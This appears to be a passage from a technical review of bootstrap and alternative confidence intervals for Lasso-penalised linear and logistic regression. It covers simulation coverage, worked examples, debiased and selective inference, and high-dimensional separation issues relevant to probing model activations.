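The perturbation bootstrap works with a random design because it keeps each row's residual with that row's features. In the slope formula above, each $(y_i - \tilde\mu_i)$ multiplies its own $x_i$, so if residuals are larger for some kinds of rows, the refits vary accordingly. The Pearson version attaches each residual to another row's features and keeps the design the same in every refit. Choudhury and Das say that it is likely to fail when the design is random because it cannot reproduce the variation in the features.

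They offer this as a remark, without a proof, and the risk is probably small if the model is correct. The average information per row then approaches the same matrix whether the design is fixed or random, and the Pearson residuals have a variance of one whatever the features are. With zero-one responses, the variance is $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, so it is correct whenever the mean is correct. The risk is greater when the residual variance depends on the features in a way the model leaves out.

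Das and Lahiri show that this can cause undercoverage in linear regression, even with a fixed design. They simulated data with ten features, six of them relevant, and an error variance that depended on the features. With 1,000 rows and skewed errors, 90% intervals from the thresholded residual bootstrap covered the four zero coefficients in 75% to 83% of datasets, compared with 89% to 92% for the perturbation bootstrap. Adding rows does not fix this, because the residual bootstrap converges to a distribution with the wrong variance.

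For linear regression with a random design, another option is Camponovo's modified pairs bootstrap. Camponovo proved that it gives the right distribution for the Lasso, even when the error variances are unequal. Das and Lahiri compared their own method with a pairs bootstrap that they describe as consistent. The two performed about equally for nonzero coefficients, but with normal errors and 1,000 rows, the pairs intervals covered the zero coefficients only 75% to 78% of the time, slightly less than with 100 rows. This result is hard to reconcile with consistency, and Das and Lahiri do not explain it.

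| Method | Regression | Design | Error variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded residual bootstrap (Chatterjee and Lahiri) | Linear | Fixed | Equal |
| Modified pairs bootstrap (Camponovo) | Linear | Random | Any |
| Perturbation bootstrap (Das and Lahiri) | Linear | Fixed or random | Any |
| Perturbation bootstrap (Choudhury and Das) | GLM | Fixed or random | As the model specifies |
| Pearson residual bootstrap (Choudhury and Das) | GLM | Fixed | As the model specifies |

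### Coverage in simulations

Choudhury and Das tested both methods on logistic regressions with 5, 7 or 8 features, of which 2, 4 or 3 respectively were relevant. The relevant coefficients were the first 2, 4 or 3 values from the list −0.5, 1.0, −1.5, 2.0. The features were normally distributed with a variance of one, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.3. For each setting they drew one design and used it for all 500 generated datasets. The table gives the coverage of a 90% joint region, which should contain all the coefficients at once in 90% of datasets.

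| Bootstrap | Features | 50 rows | 100 rows | 150 rows | 300 rows | 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 5 | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.914 | 0.898 |
| Perturbation | 7 | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| Perturbation | 8 | 0.970 | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.900 |
| Pearson | 5 | 0.798 | 0.844 | 0.866 | 0.886 | 0.898 |
| Pearson | 7 | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
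| Pearson | 8 | 0.824 | 0.858 | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.910 |

With 500 datasets, a coverage estimate near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.013, so the two methods are indistinguishable at 500 rows. At 50 rows, the perturbation regions are too large and the Pearson regions too small. Intervals for single coefficients show the same pattern, with coverage at 50 rows between 0.94 and 0.99 for the perturbation bootstrap and between 0.78 and 0.83 for the Pearson version.

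Coverage that is too high is a safer error than coverage that is too low, but it makes the intervals less informative. In the five-feature setting with 50 rows, the perturbation intervals for a coefficient of 1.0 had an average width of 1.93, so they would often include zero. With 500 rows, the average width was 0.41.

The perturbation bootstrap's intervals aren't conservative in every model. In linear and gamma regression with seven features and 50 rows, its intervals for single coefficients covered only 81% to 87% of the time. Their coverage, too, approached 90% by 500 rows.

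Choudhury and Das also varied the cutoff for logistic regression with seven features. At 50 rows, cutoffs of $n^{-1/6}$, $n^{-1/5}$, $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/3}$ all gave joint coverage between 0.97 and 0.99. A much higher cutoff, $n^{-0.0015}$, gave 0.72, and a much lower one, $n^{-0.485}$, gave 0.81. At 500 rows, every cutoff gave joint coverage between 0.897 and 0.926. But the cutoff $n^{-0.0015}$ equals 0.99 at 500 rows, so it removes the relevant coefficient of −0.5 in nearly every dataset. Good coverage in these simulations therefore does not show that the cutoff selected the right features.

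One likely reason is that the penalties were light, so the kink had little effect. This was certainly true in a second check, where Choudhury and Das set $\lambda = 0.025\sqrt n$. In the one-coefficient example, $\lambda_0 = 0.025$ gives an irrelevant feature an estimate of exactly zero with probability 0.02, compared with 0.683 for $\lambda_0 = 1$. An estimate that is so rarely zero is close to an ordinary unpenalised one, which even the naive bootstrap handles well. The simulations compare the two repaired methods only with each other, not with the naive bootstrap, so they do not measure how much the thresholding improves coverage.

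### An example with breast cancer data

Choudhury and Das applied the perturbation bootstrap to data on 116 women, some of whom had breast cancer. The logistic Lasso had nine covariates: age, body mass index (BMI) and seven blood measurements. These are some of the results:

| Covariate | Lasso estimate | Two-sided 90% interval | One-sided 90% interval in the direction of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
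| BMI | −0.128 | −0.247 to −0.038 | Below −0.075 |
| Glucose | 0.041 | −0.002 to 0.068 | Above 0.011 |
| Resistin | 0.033 | −0.005 to 0.071 | Above 0.005 |
| Age | −0.015 | −0.042 to 0.008 | Below 0.004 |
| Insulin | 0.043 | −1.316 to 0.179 | Above −0.312 |

BMI is the only covariate whose two-sided interval excludes zero. The interval implies that one extra unit of BMI multiplies the odds of cancer by between 0.78 and 0.96, with the other covariates held constant. Choudhury and Das nevertheless conclude that age, glucose and resistin also have an impact, because their intervals lie mostly on one side of zero. They note that a 2018 study by Patrício and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

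The one-sided intervals support part of this, since those for glucose and resistin exclude zero but the one for age does not. Excluding zero is also a weaker standard for these intervals, because a one-sided 90% interval leaves 10% in a single tail, while a two-sided one leaves 5% in each. If the analyst picks the direction after seeing the sign of the estimate, excluding zero is about as demanding as it would be for a two-sided 80% interval. Three of the nine intervals exclude zero here, and one or two would do so by chance on average if none of the covariates had an effect.

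The Lasso estimate for HOMA, an index of insulin resistance calculated from glucose and insulin, was exactly zero, but its two-sided interval runs from −0.554 to 1.589. A zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that a covariate has no effect, especially when the covariate shares information with others in the model.

The example also shows that whether a coefficient passes the cutoff depends on its units. For 116 rows, $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.205, and every estimate is smaller than that in magnitude. If the cutoff applies to the coefficients as printed, the thresholded Lasso is zero for all nine covariates, including BMI. The refits then imitate a population in which none of the covariates predicts cancer, so they cannot reproduce the shrinkage of BMI's coefficient. If BMI had a standard deviation of five, its coefficient in standard-deviation units would be −0.64 and would easily pass the cutoff.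 An analyst should therefore standardise the features before choosing a cutoff.

### When cross-validation chooses the penalty

The GLM theorems assume that the penalty is a fixed sequence, chosen without looking at the responses. In most of the simulations and in the cancer example, however, Choudhury and Das chose it by 10-fold cross-validation on the same data, and in the simulations they reused that value in every refit. The theorems do not cover this procedure. The penalty would change if the study were repeated, and refits with a constant penalty leave out that variation.

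In their later paper on cross-validation, Choudhury and Das solve the problem for linear regression with a fixed design, a fixed number of features, and errors that may have unequal variances. They prove that the cross-validated penalty divided by $\sqrt n$ remains random even with unlimited data. It also depends on the same noise as the estimated coefficients. The bootstrap therefore has to repeat the choice of penalty. In each draw, the analyst generates new responses $z_i$ from the perturbation bootstrap, runs K-fold cross-validation on them, and refits with the resulting penalty. With 1,000 draws and ten folds, the analyst fits the Lasso over a range of penalties 10,000 times.

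The paper's instructions are to cross-validate on the bootstrap responses, but its printed formula for the prediction error uses the original responses $y_i$. The instructions fit the method's aim, which is to repeat the entire analysis on the new data.

Choudhury and Das tested this version with 25 features, 12 of them relevant, and 500 datasets per setting. Joint coverage of a nominal 90% region was as follows:

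| Rows | Equal error variances | Unequal error variances |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.610 | 0.548 |
| 50 | 0.784 | 0.768 |
| 75 | 0.846 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 0.886 | 0.892 |

With 30 rows and equal variances, the interval for a coefficient of −0.5 covered it only 57% of the time, compared with 88% for 100 rows. Thirty rows for 25 features is far from the setting of the theorem, in which rows greatly outnumber features. The small number of refits may also have lowered coverage. Choudhury and Das used only as many refits as rows, and with 30 refits, the 5th percentile depends on the one or two lowest values.

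There is no matching theorem for logistic regression, so neither result covers a logistic probe with a cross-validated penalty. Recomputing the penalty in every draw is the natural choice there too, but it hasn't been proved valid. The simulations with a reused penalty suggest that this simpler procedure can also work with 500 rows and only a few features.

Choudhury and Das also applied the cross-validation method to data on 97 men with prostate cancer, to see which of eight clinical measurements predict the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. The two-sided 90% intervals excluded zero for cancer volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. For seminal vesicle invasion, the estimate was 0.504 and the interval was 0.230 to 1.008. The upper end is twice the estimate, which is what the formula gives when the 5th percentile of the refitted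 coefficients is exactly zero. The one-sided upper limit, which uses the 10th percentile, is also 1.008, so the Lasso dropped this feature in about a tenth of the refits or more, even though the interval excludes zero. The same pattern appears for prostate weight. An analyst who counted how often each feature survived refitting would have reported some doubt about both features that the intervals alone do not show.

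## Weak coefficients and the alternatives to bootstrap intervals

The theorems for the thresholded bootstrap assume that the true coefficient stays the same while the number of rows grows. Any nonzero coefficient, however small, eventually exceeds the shrinking cutoff, and its intervals then have the right coverage. But an analyst has a fixed number of rows, and some true coefficients may be small enough for the cutoff to remove them. Coverage for those coefficients can be far below 90%, and adding rows only changes which coefficients are affected.

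### Coverage at one true value and at every true value

Let $C_n(\beta)$ be the coverage of a 90% interval with $n$ rows when the true coefficient is $\beta$. Two different statements can both pass for "the interval is valid with enough data":

$$\text{pointwise: } \lim_{n\to\infty} C_n(\beta) = 0.9 \text{ for each } \beta, \qquad\quad \text{uniform: } \lim_{n\to\infty}\, \inf_{\beta}\, C_n(\beta) \ge 0.9 .$$

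Pointwise coverage allows the required number of rows to depend on $\beta$. If a coefficient of 0.5 needs 100 rows, one of 0.05 needs 10,000, one of 0.005 needs a million, and so on, coverage is correct in the limit for each coefficient, but no number of rows is enough for all of them. Uniform coverage requires a single number of rows that works for every true value of $\beta$. Choudhury and Das prove pointwise coverage.

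The one-coefficient example shows how large the difference can be. The unit is again one standard error of the unpenalised estimate and the penalty is 1, so the Lasso moves the unpenalised estimate one unit towards zero. Suppose the cutoff sets the Lasso estimate to zero before the refits. The data for the refits are then generated with a true coefficient of zero, and the 95th percentile of the refits' errors is 1.645 − 1 = 0.645. By symmetry the 5th percentile is −0.645, so the 90% interval is the Lasso estimate plus or minus 0.645.

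- If the true value is 0, the interval covers it when the noise $Z$ lies between −1.645 and 1.645, which has probability 0.90.
- If the true value is 2, the Lasso estimate is $1 + Z$ (unless it is zero), and it has to lie between 1.355 and 2.645. This requires $Z$ between 0.355 and 1.645, which has probability 0.950 − 0.639 = 0.311.

So a nominal 90% interval covers a true value of 2 about 31% of the time. *Confidence Sets Based on Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators in Gaussian Regression* (Pötscher and Schneider, 2008) gives an exact formula for the coverage of fixed-width intervals around the Lasso estimate when features are uncorrelated and the noise is normal. With these numbers, the formula gives 90% coverage for true values with magnitude up to 0.645 and 31.1% for all larger ones.

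This calculation assumes that the cutoff always removes the estimate, which holds only in the limit. With a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$, the cutoff $n^{-1/3}$ equals $n^{1/6}$ standard errors, which grows without limit, so the cutoff eventually removes any effect of two standard errors. With 100 rows the cutoff is only 2.15 standard errors, and about 12% of estimates pass it when the true value is 2. Coverage is still 31% because the misses come mainly from low estimates, which the cutoff removes.

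With 100 rows, coverage is this low for true values between about 0.6 and 2.8 standard errors, or coefficients between 0.06 and 0.28. With 10,000 rows, the range is 0.6 to 5.3 standard errors, or coefficients between 0.006 and 0.053. A coefficient of 0.2 therefore has 31% coverage with 100 rows and correct coverage with 10,000, but a coefficient of 0.02 still has only 31% coverage with 10,000 rows.

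The main problem is the upper end of the interval, which is often too low. When the true value is 2, the interval lies entirely below it in 64% of studies and entirely above it in 5%. The lower end equals the unpenalised estimate minus 1.645, as in an ordinary regression, so the interval is as good as the ordinary one for deciding whether a positive estimate differs from zero, but it is misleading about how large the effect could be. The naive bootstrap does somewhat better, covering a true value of 2 in 45% of studies, because its interval reaches up to twice the Lasso estimate for moderate estimates. Thresholding therefore improves the bootstrap when the true value is zero but makes it worse when the true value is just above zero.

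The interval's width and coverage depend heavily on the size of the penalty. For a penalty of $\lambda_0$ standard errors (below 1.645), the interval is the estimate plus or minus $1.645-\lambda_0$. Its coverage of a true value of 2 that the cutoff removes is $\Phi(1.645) - \Phi(2\lambda_0 - 1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Penalty $\lambda_0$ | Interval around the Lasso estimate | Coverage at 0 | Coverage at 2 |
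|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | ± 1.62 | 90% | 89% |
| 0.25 | ± 1.40 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5 | ± 1.15 | 90% | 69% |
| 1 | ± 0.65 | 90% | 31% |

Choudhury and Das's simulations provide little evidence about this problem because they did not test weak effects. Their smallest nonzero coefficient was 0.5, well above their usual cutoff at every sample size. The widths of their intervals suggest that this cutoff was also less than one standard error throughout, far from the limiting case.

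### Why a better cutoff does not help

Changing the cutoff cannot remove the problem. In *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, Leeb and Pötscher (2007) prove a result for any estimator that, like the thresholded Lasso, sets irrelevant coefficients to exactly zero with probability approaching one. Its worst-case squared error, measured in squared standard errors, grows without limit as rows are added. The same error stays bounded for ordinary least squares.

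Their proof starts with a true coefficient of zero, for which the estimator returns zero with probability approaching one. Moving the true coefficient to $s$ standard errors from zero changes the distribution of the data too little to alter this limit, so the estimator still returns zero with probability approaching one. Its error is then $s$ standard errors, and the argument works for any $s$. Large coefficients on other features do not prevent this, since one zero coefficient is enough.

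The title refers to an estimator by the statistician Joseph Hodges, which equals the sample mean if the mean's absolute value is greater than $n^{-1/4}$ and zero otherwise. With 10,000 observations and a noise variance of one, the threshold is 0.1 and the standard error of the sample mean is 0.01. If the true mean is 0.05, the estimate is almost always zero, which is an error of five standard errors, and the squared error is 25 times that of the sample mean. With 100 million observations and a true mean of 0.005, the ratio is 2,500.

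Leeb and Pötscher also reran a published simulation of SCAD, a penalty designed not to shrink large coefficients. The original simulation used a single set of true coefficients, which favoured SCAD. When Leeb and Pötscher moved some coefficients slightly away from zero, SCAD could perform much worse than least squares. When they tuned SCAD to find the zeros, its worst-case performance relative to least squares deteriorated as the sample grew. A simulation with only zeros and large effects can therefore make an unreliable method look reliable.

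Widening an interval centred on the Lasso estimate can still give it uniform coverage. In the example with a penalty of 1, Pötscher and Schneider's formula gives the estimate plus or minus 2.28 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for an unpenalised estimate. The interval must be much wider if the estimator finds the zeros reliably. With a cutoff of $n^{-1/3}$ and 10,000 rows, a uniform 90% interval around an estimate that is set to zero below the cutoff needs a half-width of about 0.059, compared with 0.016 for the ordinary interval, and the ratio keeps growing as rows are added. With a handful of features and hundreds of rows, ordinary unpenalised regression gives the shortest of these intervals.

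Another response is to assume that weak effects do not exist. Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, note that reliable selection requires every nonzero coefficient to exceed

$$C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log p}{n}}, \qquad C \ge \tfrac12 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the features are standardised. With 1,000 features, this is at least 1.9 standard errors. Zhang and Zhang argue that neither the data nor the underlying science usually supports such an assumption.

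The assumption that effects are strong enough remains common. In *Model-based bootstrap inference for Cox models after Lasso selection*, Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026) select features for a survival model with the Lasso, refit the model without a penalty, and bootstrap the refitted model with the selected features held fixed. Their proof relies on the Lasso finding exactly the right features with probability approaching one, which requires strong enough effects.

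### Adding back the shrinkage

The debiased Lasso, also called the desparsified Lasso, aims at 90% coverage for each coefficient without assuming that all effects are strong. It uses what remains in the residuals to estimate how much the penalty shrank each coefficient, and adds that amount back. In linear regression, let $X_j$ be the column of the design for feature $j$. Zhang and Zhang run a second Lasso that predicts $X_j$ from all the other features, and keep its residual $r_j$, the part of feature $j$ that the other features do not predict. The corrected estimate is

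$$\hat b_j = \hat\beta_j + \frac{r_j^\top (y - X\hat\beta)}{r_j^\top X_j},$$

and the 90% interval is

$$\hat b_j \pm 1.645\;\hat\sigma\,\frac{\|r_j\|_2}{|r_j^\top X_j|} .$$

With a single feature, $r_j$ is the feature itself and the correction restores the unpenalised estimate exactly. If that estimate is 2, the Lasso reduces it to 1 and the correction adds 1 back, giving an interval from 0.36 to 3.65. Intervals built this way cover the true value 90% of the time, whatever it is.

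With more features than rows, least squares has no unique solution, because the other features can predict $X_j$ perfectly and leave no residual. The second Lasso avoids this by predicting $X_j$ imperfectly, at the price of some leftover bias:

$$\hat b_j - \beta_j = \frac{r_j^\top \varepsilon}{r_j^\top X_j} + \sum_{k\neq j} \frac{r_j^\top X_k}{r_j^\top X_j}\,(\beta_k - \hat\beta_k),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the responses. The first term is normal if the noise is normal. The second is small if $r_j$ is nearly uncorrelated with the other features and the Lasso's errors on those features are small in total.

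van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, give conditions under which the second term becomes negligible. The number of relevant features must be small compared with $\sqrt n/\log p$, and each feature must depend directly on only a limited number of others. For 500 rows and 1,000 features, $\sqrt n/\log p$ is about 3. The condition describes a rate and not a strict limit, but it means that the true regression has to be very sparse. Under these conditions van de Geer and colleagues prove uniform coverage, which they call "honest".

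The method extends to GLMs. For logistic regression the corrected estimate is

$$\hat b = \hat\beta + \hat\Theta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \hat\mu_i)\,x_i ,$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the fitted probability and $\hat\Theta$ is an approximate inverse of the average information per row. Van de Geer and colleagues build $\hat\Theta$ from one extra Lasso per feature. Javanmard and Montanari proposed a closely related method in 2014 that computes the approximate inverse directly.

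The corrected estimates are approximately normal whether or not the true coefficient is zero, so there is no longer a kink that the bootstrap could put in the wrong place. Resampling is most useful here for building intervals that should all contain their targets at once. With 1,000 independent estimates, each interval would have to extend 3.9 standard errors either side of its estimate for all of them to contain their targets in 90% of studies, compared with 1.645 for a single interval. Correlated estimates need a smaller multiple, which the bootstrap can estimate.

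*Simultaneous Inference for High-dimensional Linear Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2016) does this by bootstrapping the leading, linear part of the estimate, and extends its results to GLMs. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (Dezeure, Bühlmann and Zhang, 2016) recommends repeating the entire correction in each refit. Its version is for linear regression and allows non-normal errors with unequal variances.

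The debiased Lasso takes extra computing time and loses sparsity, since it gives every feature a nonzero estimate. Its interval may also exclude the Lasso estimate that the analyst reports beside it. Weak effects remain hard to detect. In the one-feature example, the interval excludes zero in only 64% of studies when the true value is 2.

### Conditioning on the selected features

Analysts often report only the features that the Lasso selected, but ordinary intervals are not valid after this selection. The selective inference method that Lee, Sun, Sun and Taylor published in 2016 accounts for the selection by basing intervals on how the estimate would vary across only those repeated studies in which the Lasso selected the same features with the same signs. Analysts can also account for it by selecting features on one part of the data and testing them on the rest.

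The target is the coefficient of feature $j$ in a least-squares regression on the selected features alone, so it changes if the selection changes. Its estimate is a weighted sum of the responses, $T = \eta^\top y$. The selection is equivalent to a set of linear inequalities on the responses, and with the rest of the data held fixed, these confine $T$ to a range from $V^-$ to $V^+$. If the noise is normal, $T$ therefore follows a normal distribution cut off at the two ends of that range. The 90% interval from $L$ to $U$ solves

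$$F_L(T) = 0.95, \qquad F_U(T) = 0.05,$$

where $F_m$ is the cumulative distribution of a normal variable with mean $m$ that is restricted to the range, and whose variance is that of $T$ before selection.

In the one-feature example, the Lasso selects the feature with a positive sign when the unpenalised estimate exceeds 1. An estimate of 2 gives an interval from −1.19 to 3.60, but an estimate of 1.1, just past the boundary, gives one from −28.9 to 1.5. Even a strongly negative true value is hard to rule out this close to the boundary, because the calculation uses only studies that select the feature with a positive sign, however rare they would be under that value. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that intervals of this kind have infinite expected width.

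The method guarantees correct coverage for the features that the analyst reports, given that the Lasso selected them, which suits how people report Lasso results. It doesn't assume that the selection is right, but it provides no intervals for features that the Lasso dropped. Lee and colleagues' result also assumes a penalty chosen without using the responses, which ordinary cross-validation violates.

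### Average coverage

Harris and Breheny change the aim. Instead of 90% coverage for every coefficient, they ask for 90% on average over the $p$ coefficients in the regression:

$$\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p P(\text{interval } j \text{ contains } \beta_j) = 0.9 .$$

They argue that someone who uses the Lasso has already accepted estimates shrunk towards zero, so the intervals should reflect that choice. The Lasso penalty is equivalent to a prior distribution that concentrates coefficients near zero, and intervals from a Bayesian posterior have the right coverage on average over the prior.

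Their relaxed Lasso posterior combines this prior with a regression on the selected features. For coefficient $j$ the posterior density is proportional to

$$\exp\Big\{-\frac{\tilde n_j}{2\sigma^2}\Big[(\beta_j-\tilde\beta_j)^2 + 2\lambda|\beta_j|\Big]\Big\},$$

where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the least-squares estimate when feature $j$ is fitted together with the selected features, and $\tilde n_j$ is the effective number of rows that carry separate information about feature $j$. The penalty $\lambda$ here is on the scale that averages the squared error over rows. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this distribution. Unlike selective inference, the method gives an interval for every feature, including those with a Lasso estimate of zero.

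The table below shows each method's results on the one-feature example, with a penalty of 1 and the cutoff for 100 rows. For selective inference, coverage is calculated only over studies in which the Lasso selected the feature with the given sign.

| Method | Interval if the unpenalised estimate is 2 | Coverage at 0 | Coverage at 2 | Coverage at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive bootstrap | 0.36 to 2.00 | 90% | 45% | 90% |
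| Thresholded bootstrap | 0.36 to 1.65 | 90% | 31% | 90% |
| Debiased Lasso | 0.36 to 3.65 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Selective inference | −1.19 to 3.60 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Relaxed Lasso posterior | −0.14 to 2.69 | 98% | 78% | 74% |

Intervals from the relaxed Lasso posterior cover zero coefficients too often and large ones too rarely. In one setting that Harris and Breheny simulated, 91 of the 101 coefficients were zero. The 80% intervals covered these 96% of the time, but covered the two largest coefficients only 33% of the time. Coverage averaged over all coefficients was 91%, which is above the intended level and hides the poor coverage of the largest effects.

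Harris and Breheny acknowledge this objection and reply that it applies equally to the Lasso estimates. They also show that a penalty that shrinks large coefficients less raises coverage of the largest ones to 69%. Average coverage may be enough to describe a whole regression, but it gives little support to a claim about one prominent feature.

The intervals can still exclude the Lasso estimate, because $\tilde\beta_j$ comes from a regression without shrinkage. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *Alternative Likelihood Approximations for High-Dimensional Intervals for Lasso*, correct this by recentring the normal part so that the posterior peaks at the Lasso estimate. Coverage is still high for coefficients near zero and lower for large ones.

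### The methods on the same data

In their first paper, Harris and Breheny compared the three alternatives on two datasets. One covers 816 infants with symptoms of pneumonia and has 66 features that might predict how severe the illness is. The other covers 120 rats and has the activity of 18,975 genes in the eye, which might predict the activity of another gene, Trim32, which is linked to a genetic disorder.

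| | Debiased Lasso | Relaxed Lasso posterior | Selective inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants: intervals produced | 66 | 66 | 32 |
| Infants: intervals that exclude zero | 25 | 19 | 8 |
| Rats: intervals produced | 18,975 | 18,975 | 66 |
| Rats: intervals that exclude zero | 989 | 77 | 66 |
| Rats: computing time | Over 6 hours | 1.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

On the infant data, where rows greatly outnumber features, the debiased and relaxed-Lasso intervals are broadly similar. On the rat data, they lead to different conclusions about hundreds of genes. The 989 debiased intervals that exclude zero should not all be counted as discoveries. If no gene had any effect, about 950 of 18,975 valid 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance, as would about 3,800 valid 80% intervals. Harris and Breheny used 80% in their simulations and do not state a separate level for the rat data. The gene's Lasso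 estimate falls outside 981 of the debiased intervals, compared with 71 of the relaxed-Lasso intervals.

All 66 selective intervals for the rats are infinite on one side. None contains zero, and 62 lie entirely on the opposite side of zero from the Lasso estimate. The one-feature example shows how an estimate close to the selection boundary can produce such an interval. Harris and Breheny also chose the penalty by cross-validation, which Lee and colleagues' theorem does not cover, so the result is not a clean test of the method. Infinite intervals were common in their simulations too. With 100 rows and 101 features, the Lasso selected nothing in 274 of 1,000 datasets, and 571 of the other 726 had at least one infinite interval.

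No one knows the true coefficients for the rat data, so these counts measure disagreement, not accuracy. In the simulations, where the true coefficients are known, the debiased Lasso had nearly the same coverage for small and large coefficients, and its average coverage was close to the intended 80%. It was also by far the slowest method, because it fits an additional Lasso for every feature.

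## More features than examples, and features that duplicate one another

The bootstrap theorems for the Lasso keep the number of features $p$ fixed while the number of rows $n$ grows. Probes rarely fit this setting. Even a fairly small language model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and an SAE can have millions of latents, while a researcher may have only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts. When $p/n$ is not small, the bootstrap gives misleading intervals even for ordinary regression without a penalty.

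### Linear regression without a penalty

El Karoui and Purdom simulated linear regressions with 500 rows and fewer features than rows, and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for one coefficient. The conditions were close to ideal, since the model was correct and the features and errors were independent and normal. Even so, one of the two standard bootstraps gave intervals that were too narrow, and the other gave intervals that were too wide.

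| $p/n$ | Residual bootstrap: intervals that miss the target | Pairs bootstrap: intervals that miss the target | Pairs bootstrap: reported variance relative to the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% to 15% | Below 5% | About 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | About 20% | Close to 0% | About 3 times |

Residual-bootstrap intervals are too narrow because a regression with many features fits part of the noise, leaving residuals smaller than the true errors. On average, the variance of the residuals is $1-p/n$ times the error variance. At $p/n = 0.5$, the intervals are therefore about 0.71 times as wide as they should be. A normal 95% interval of that width misses its target 17% of the time, which accounts for most of the simulated error rate.

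In least squares, dividing each residual by $\sqrt{1-h_i}$, where $h_i$ measures how strongly row $i$'s response affects its own fitted value, restored the coverage in the simulations. A similar correction did not help for regressions that are less sensitive to outliers. The perturbation bootstrap for linear regression also builds its new responses from the fitted residuals, so without a penalty or a correction it has the same problem.

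Pairs-bootstrap intervals are too wide because a resample contains only about 63% of the original rows. With 500 rows and 250 features, a typical refit has 316 distinct rows, so $p/n$ is effectively 0.79 instead of 0.5, and the refitted estimates vary much more than the original estimate would across new datasets. Once $p/n$ exceeds 0.63, a resample usually has fewer distinct rows than features, and least squares no longer has a unique solution.

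At $p/n = 0.5$, the pairs bootstrap intervals were 80% wider than necessary for normal features, and up to 3.5 times the correct width when some rows had much larger feature values than others. El Karoui and Purdom found random row weights that give the right variance, but the right weights depend on the distribution of the features. At $p/n = 0.5$, setting their tuning constant to 0.95 instead of the correct 0.92 makes the variance about 30% too large.

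### Logistic regression without a penalty

When $p/n$ is not small, unpenalised logistic regression coefficients are too large on average, and the bootstrap exaggerates this bias. Zhao and Candès (2022), in *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, simulated 4,000 rows and 400 features, 50 of them relevant. Estimates of a coefficient whose true value was 4.78 averaged 5.56. Their standard deviation was 1.34, while the usual formula gave 1.15.

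They compared several 90% intervals. One came from the parametric bootstrap, which keeps the features and draws new labels from the fitted probabilities.

| Method | Coverage of one nonzero coefficient | Average coverage of all 400 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Usual standard-error formula | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Parametric bootstrap | 61.2% | 84.5% |
| Pairs bootstrap | 66.6% | 87.8% |
| Resized bootstrap | 88.6% | 89.7% |

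The pairs bootstrap's intervals therefore contain the true coefficient far too rarely here, although in linear regression they contain it too often. The method still overstates the standard error, which makes the intervals wide, but it also overstates the bias, which puts them in the wrong place. Average coverage over all 400 coefficients hides most of this problem because the bias multiplies each coefficient and so has no effect on the 350 that are zero.

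The parametric bootstrap fails for a different reason. Its labels come from coefficients that are already too large, so they are easier to predict than the real labels, and a stronger signal makes both the bias and the variance of the refits larger. Zhao and Candès's resized bootstrap shrinks the coefficients before drawing the labels:

1. Fit the unpenalised regression to get $\hat\beta$.
2. Use leave-one-out fits, or an approximation to them, to estimate how much $x^\top\hat\beta$ varies across new rows.
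3. For a range of factors $s$ between 0 and 1, draw labels from the model with coefficients $s\hat\beta$, refit, and estimate the same variation. Keep the $s$ that reproduces the value from step 2.
4. With that $s$, draw new labels and refit many times. Estimate one inflation factor $\hat\alpha$ by comparing the average refitted coefficients with $s\hat\beta$, and take each coefficient's standard error $\hat\sigma_j$ from the spread of its refits.
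5. Report the 90% interval $(\hat\beta_j \pm 1.645\,\hat\sigma_j)/\hat\alpha$.

A hundred refits in step 4 were enough. The evidence for the method comes from simulations, and Zhao and Candès expect the method to be inaccurate for very large coefficients. The method also assumes that the logistic model is correct. The size of the problem depends on the model as well as on $p/n$. In a Poisson regression with the same 4,000 rows and 400 features, the estimates were almost unbiased and the usual formula gave close to 90% coverage.

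### When the classes can be separated

All of this requires the unpenalised logistic fit to exist, and for many probes it doesn't. Suppose some coefficients $w$ make $x_i^\top w$ positive for every text labelled one and negative for every text labelled zero. Multiplying $w$ by larger and larger numbers moves every fitted probability closer to its label and raises the log-likelihood towards its upper limit of zero, so no finite coefficients maximise it. Software that reports an answer anyway has stopped early, and the size of the coefficients depends on its stopping rule.

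With at least as many features as rows, such a $w$ almost always exists, whatever the labels are. If the rows are linearly independent, some $w$ satisfies $x_i^\top w = 1$ for every row labeled one and $x_i^\top w = -1$ for every row labeled zero. Separation can also happen with fewer features. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that when the labels are coin flips, the probability of separation is the chance that $n-1$ coin tosses give fewer than $p$ heads. Separation therefore becomes likely once $p$ passes $n/2$, or at a smaller $p$ if the features predict the labels.

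Resampling makes separation more likely. With 1,000 texts, coin-flip labels and 400 features, the original data are almost certainly not separable, because 400 is well below half the number of texts. But a pairs resample has only about 632 distinct texts, and 400 is more than half of that, so nearly every resample is separable and its refit has no finite solution.

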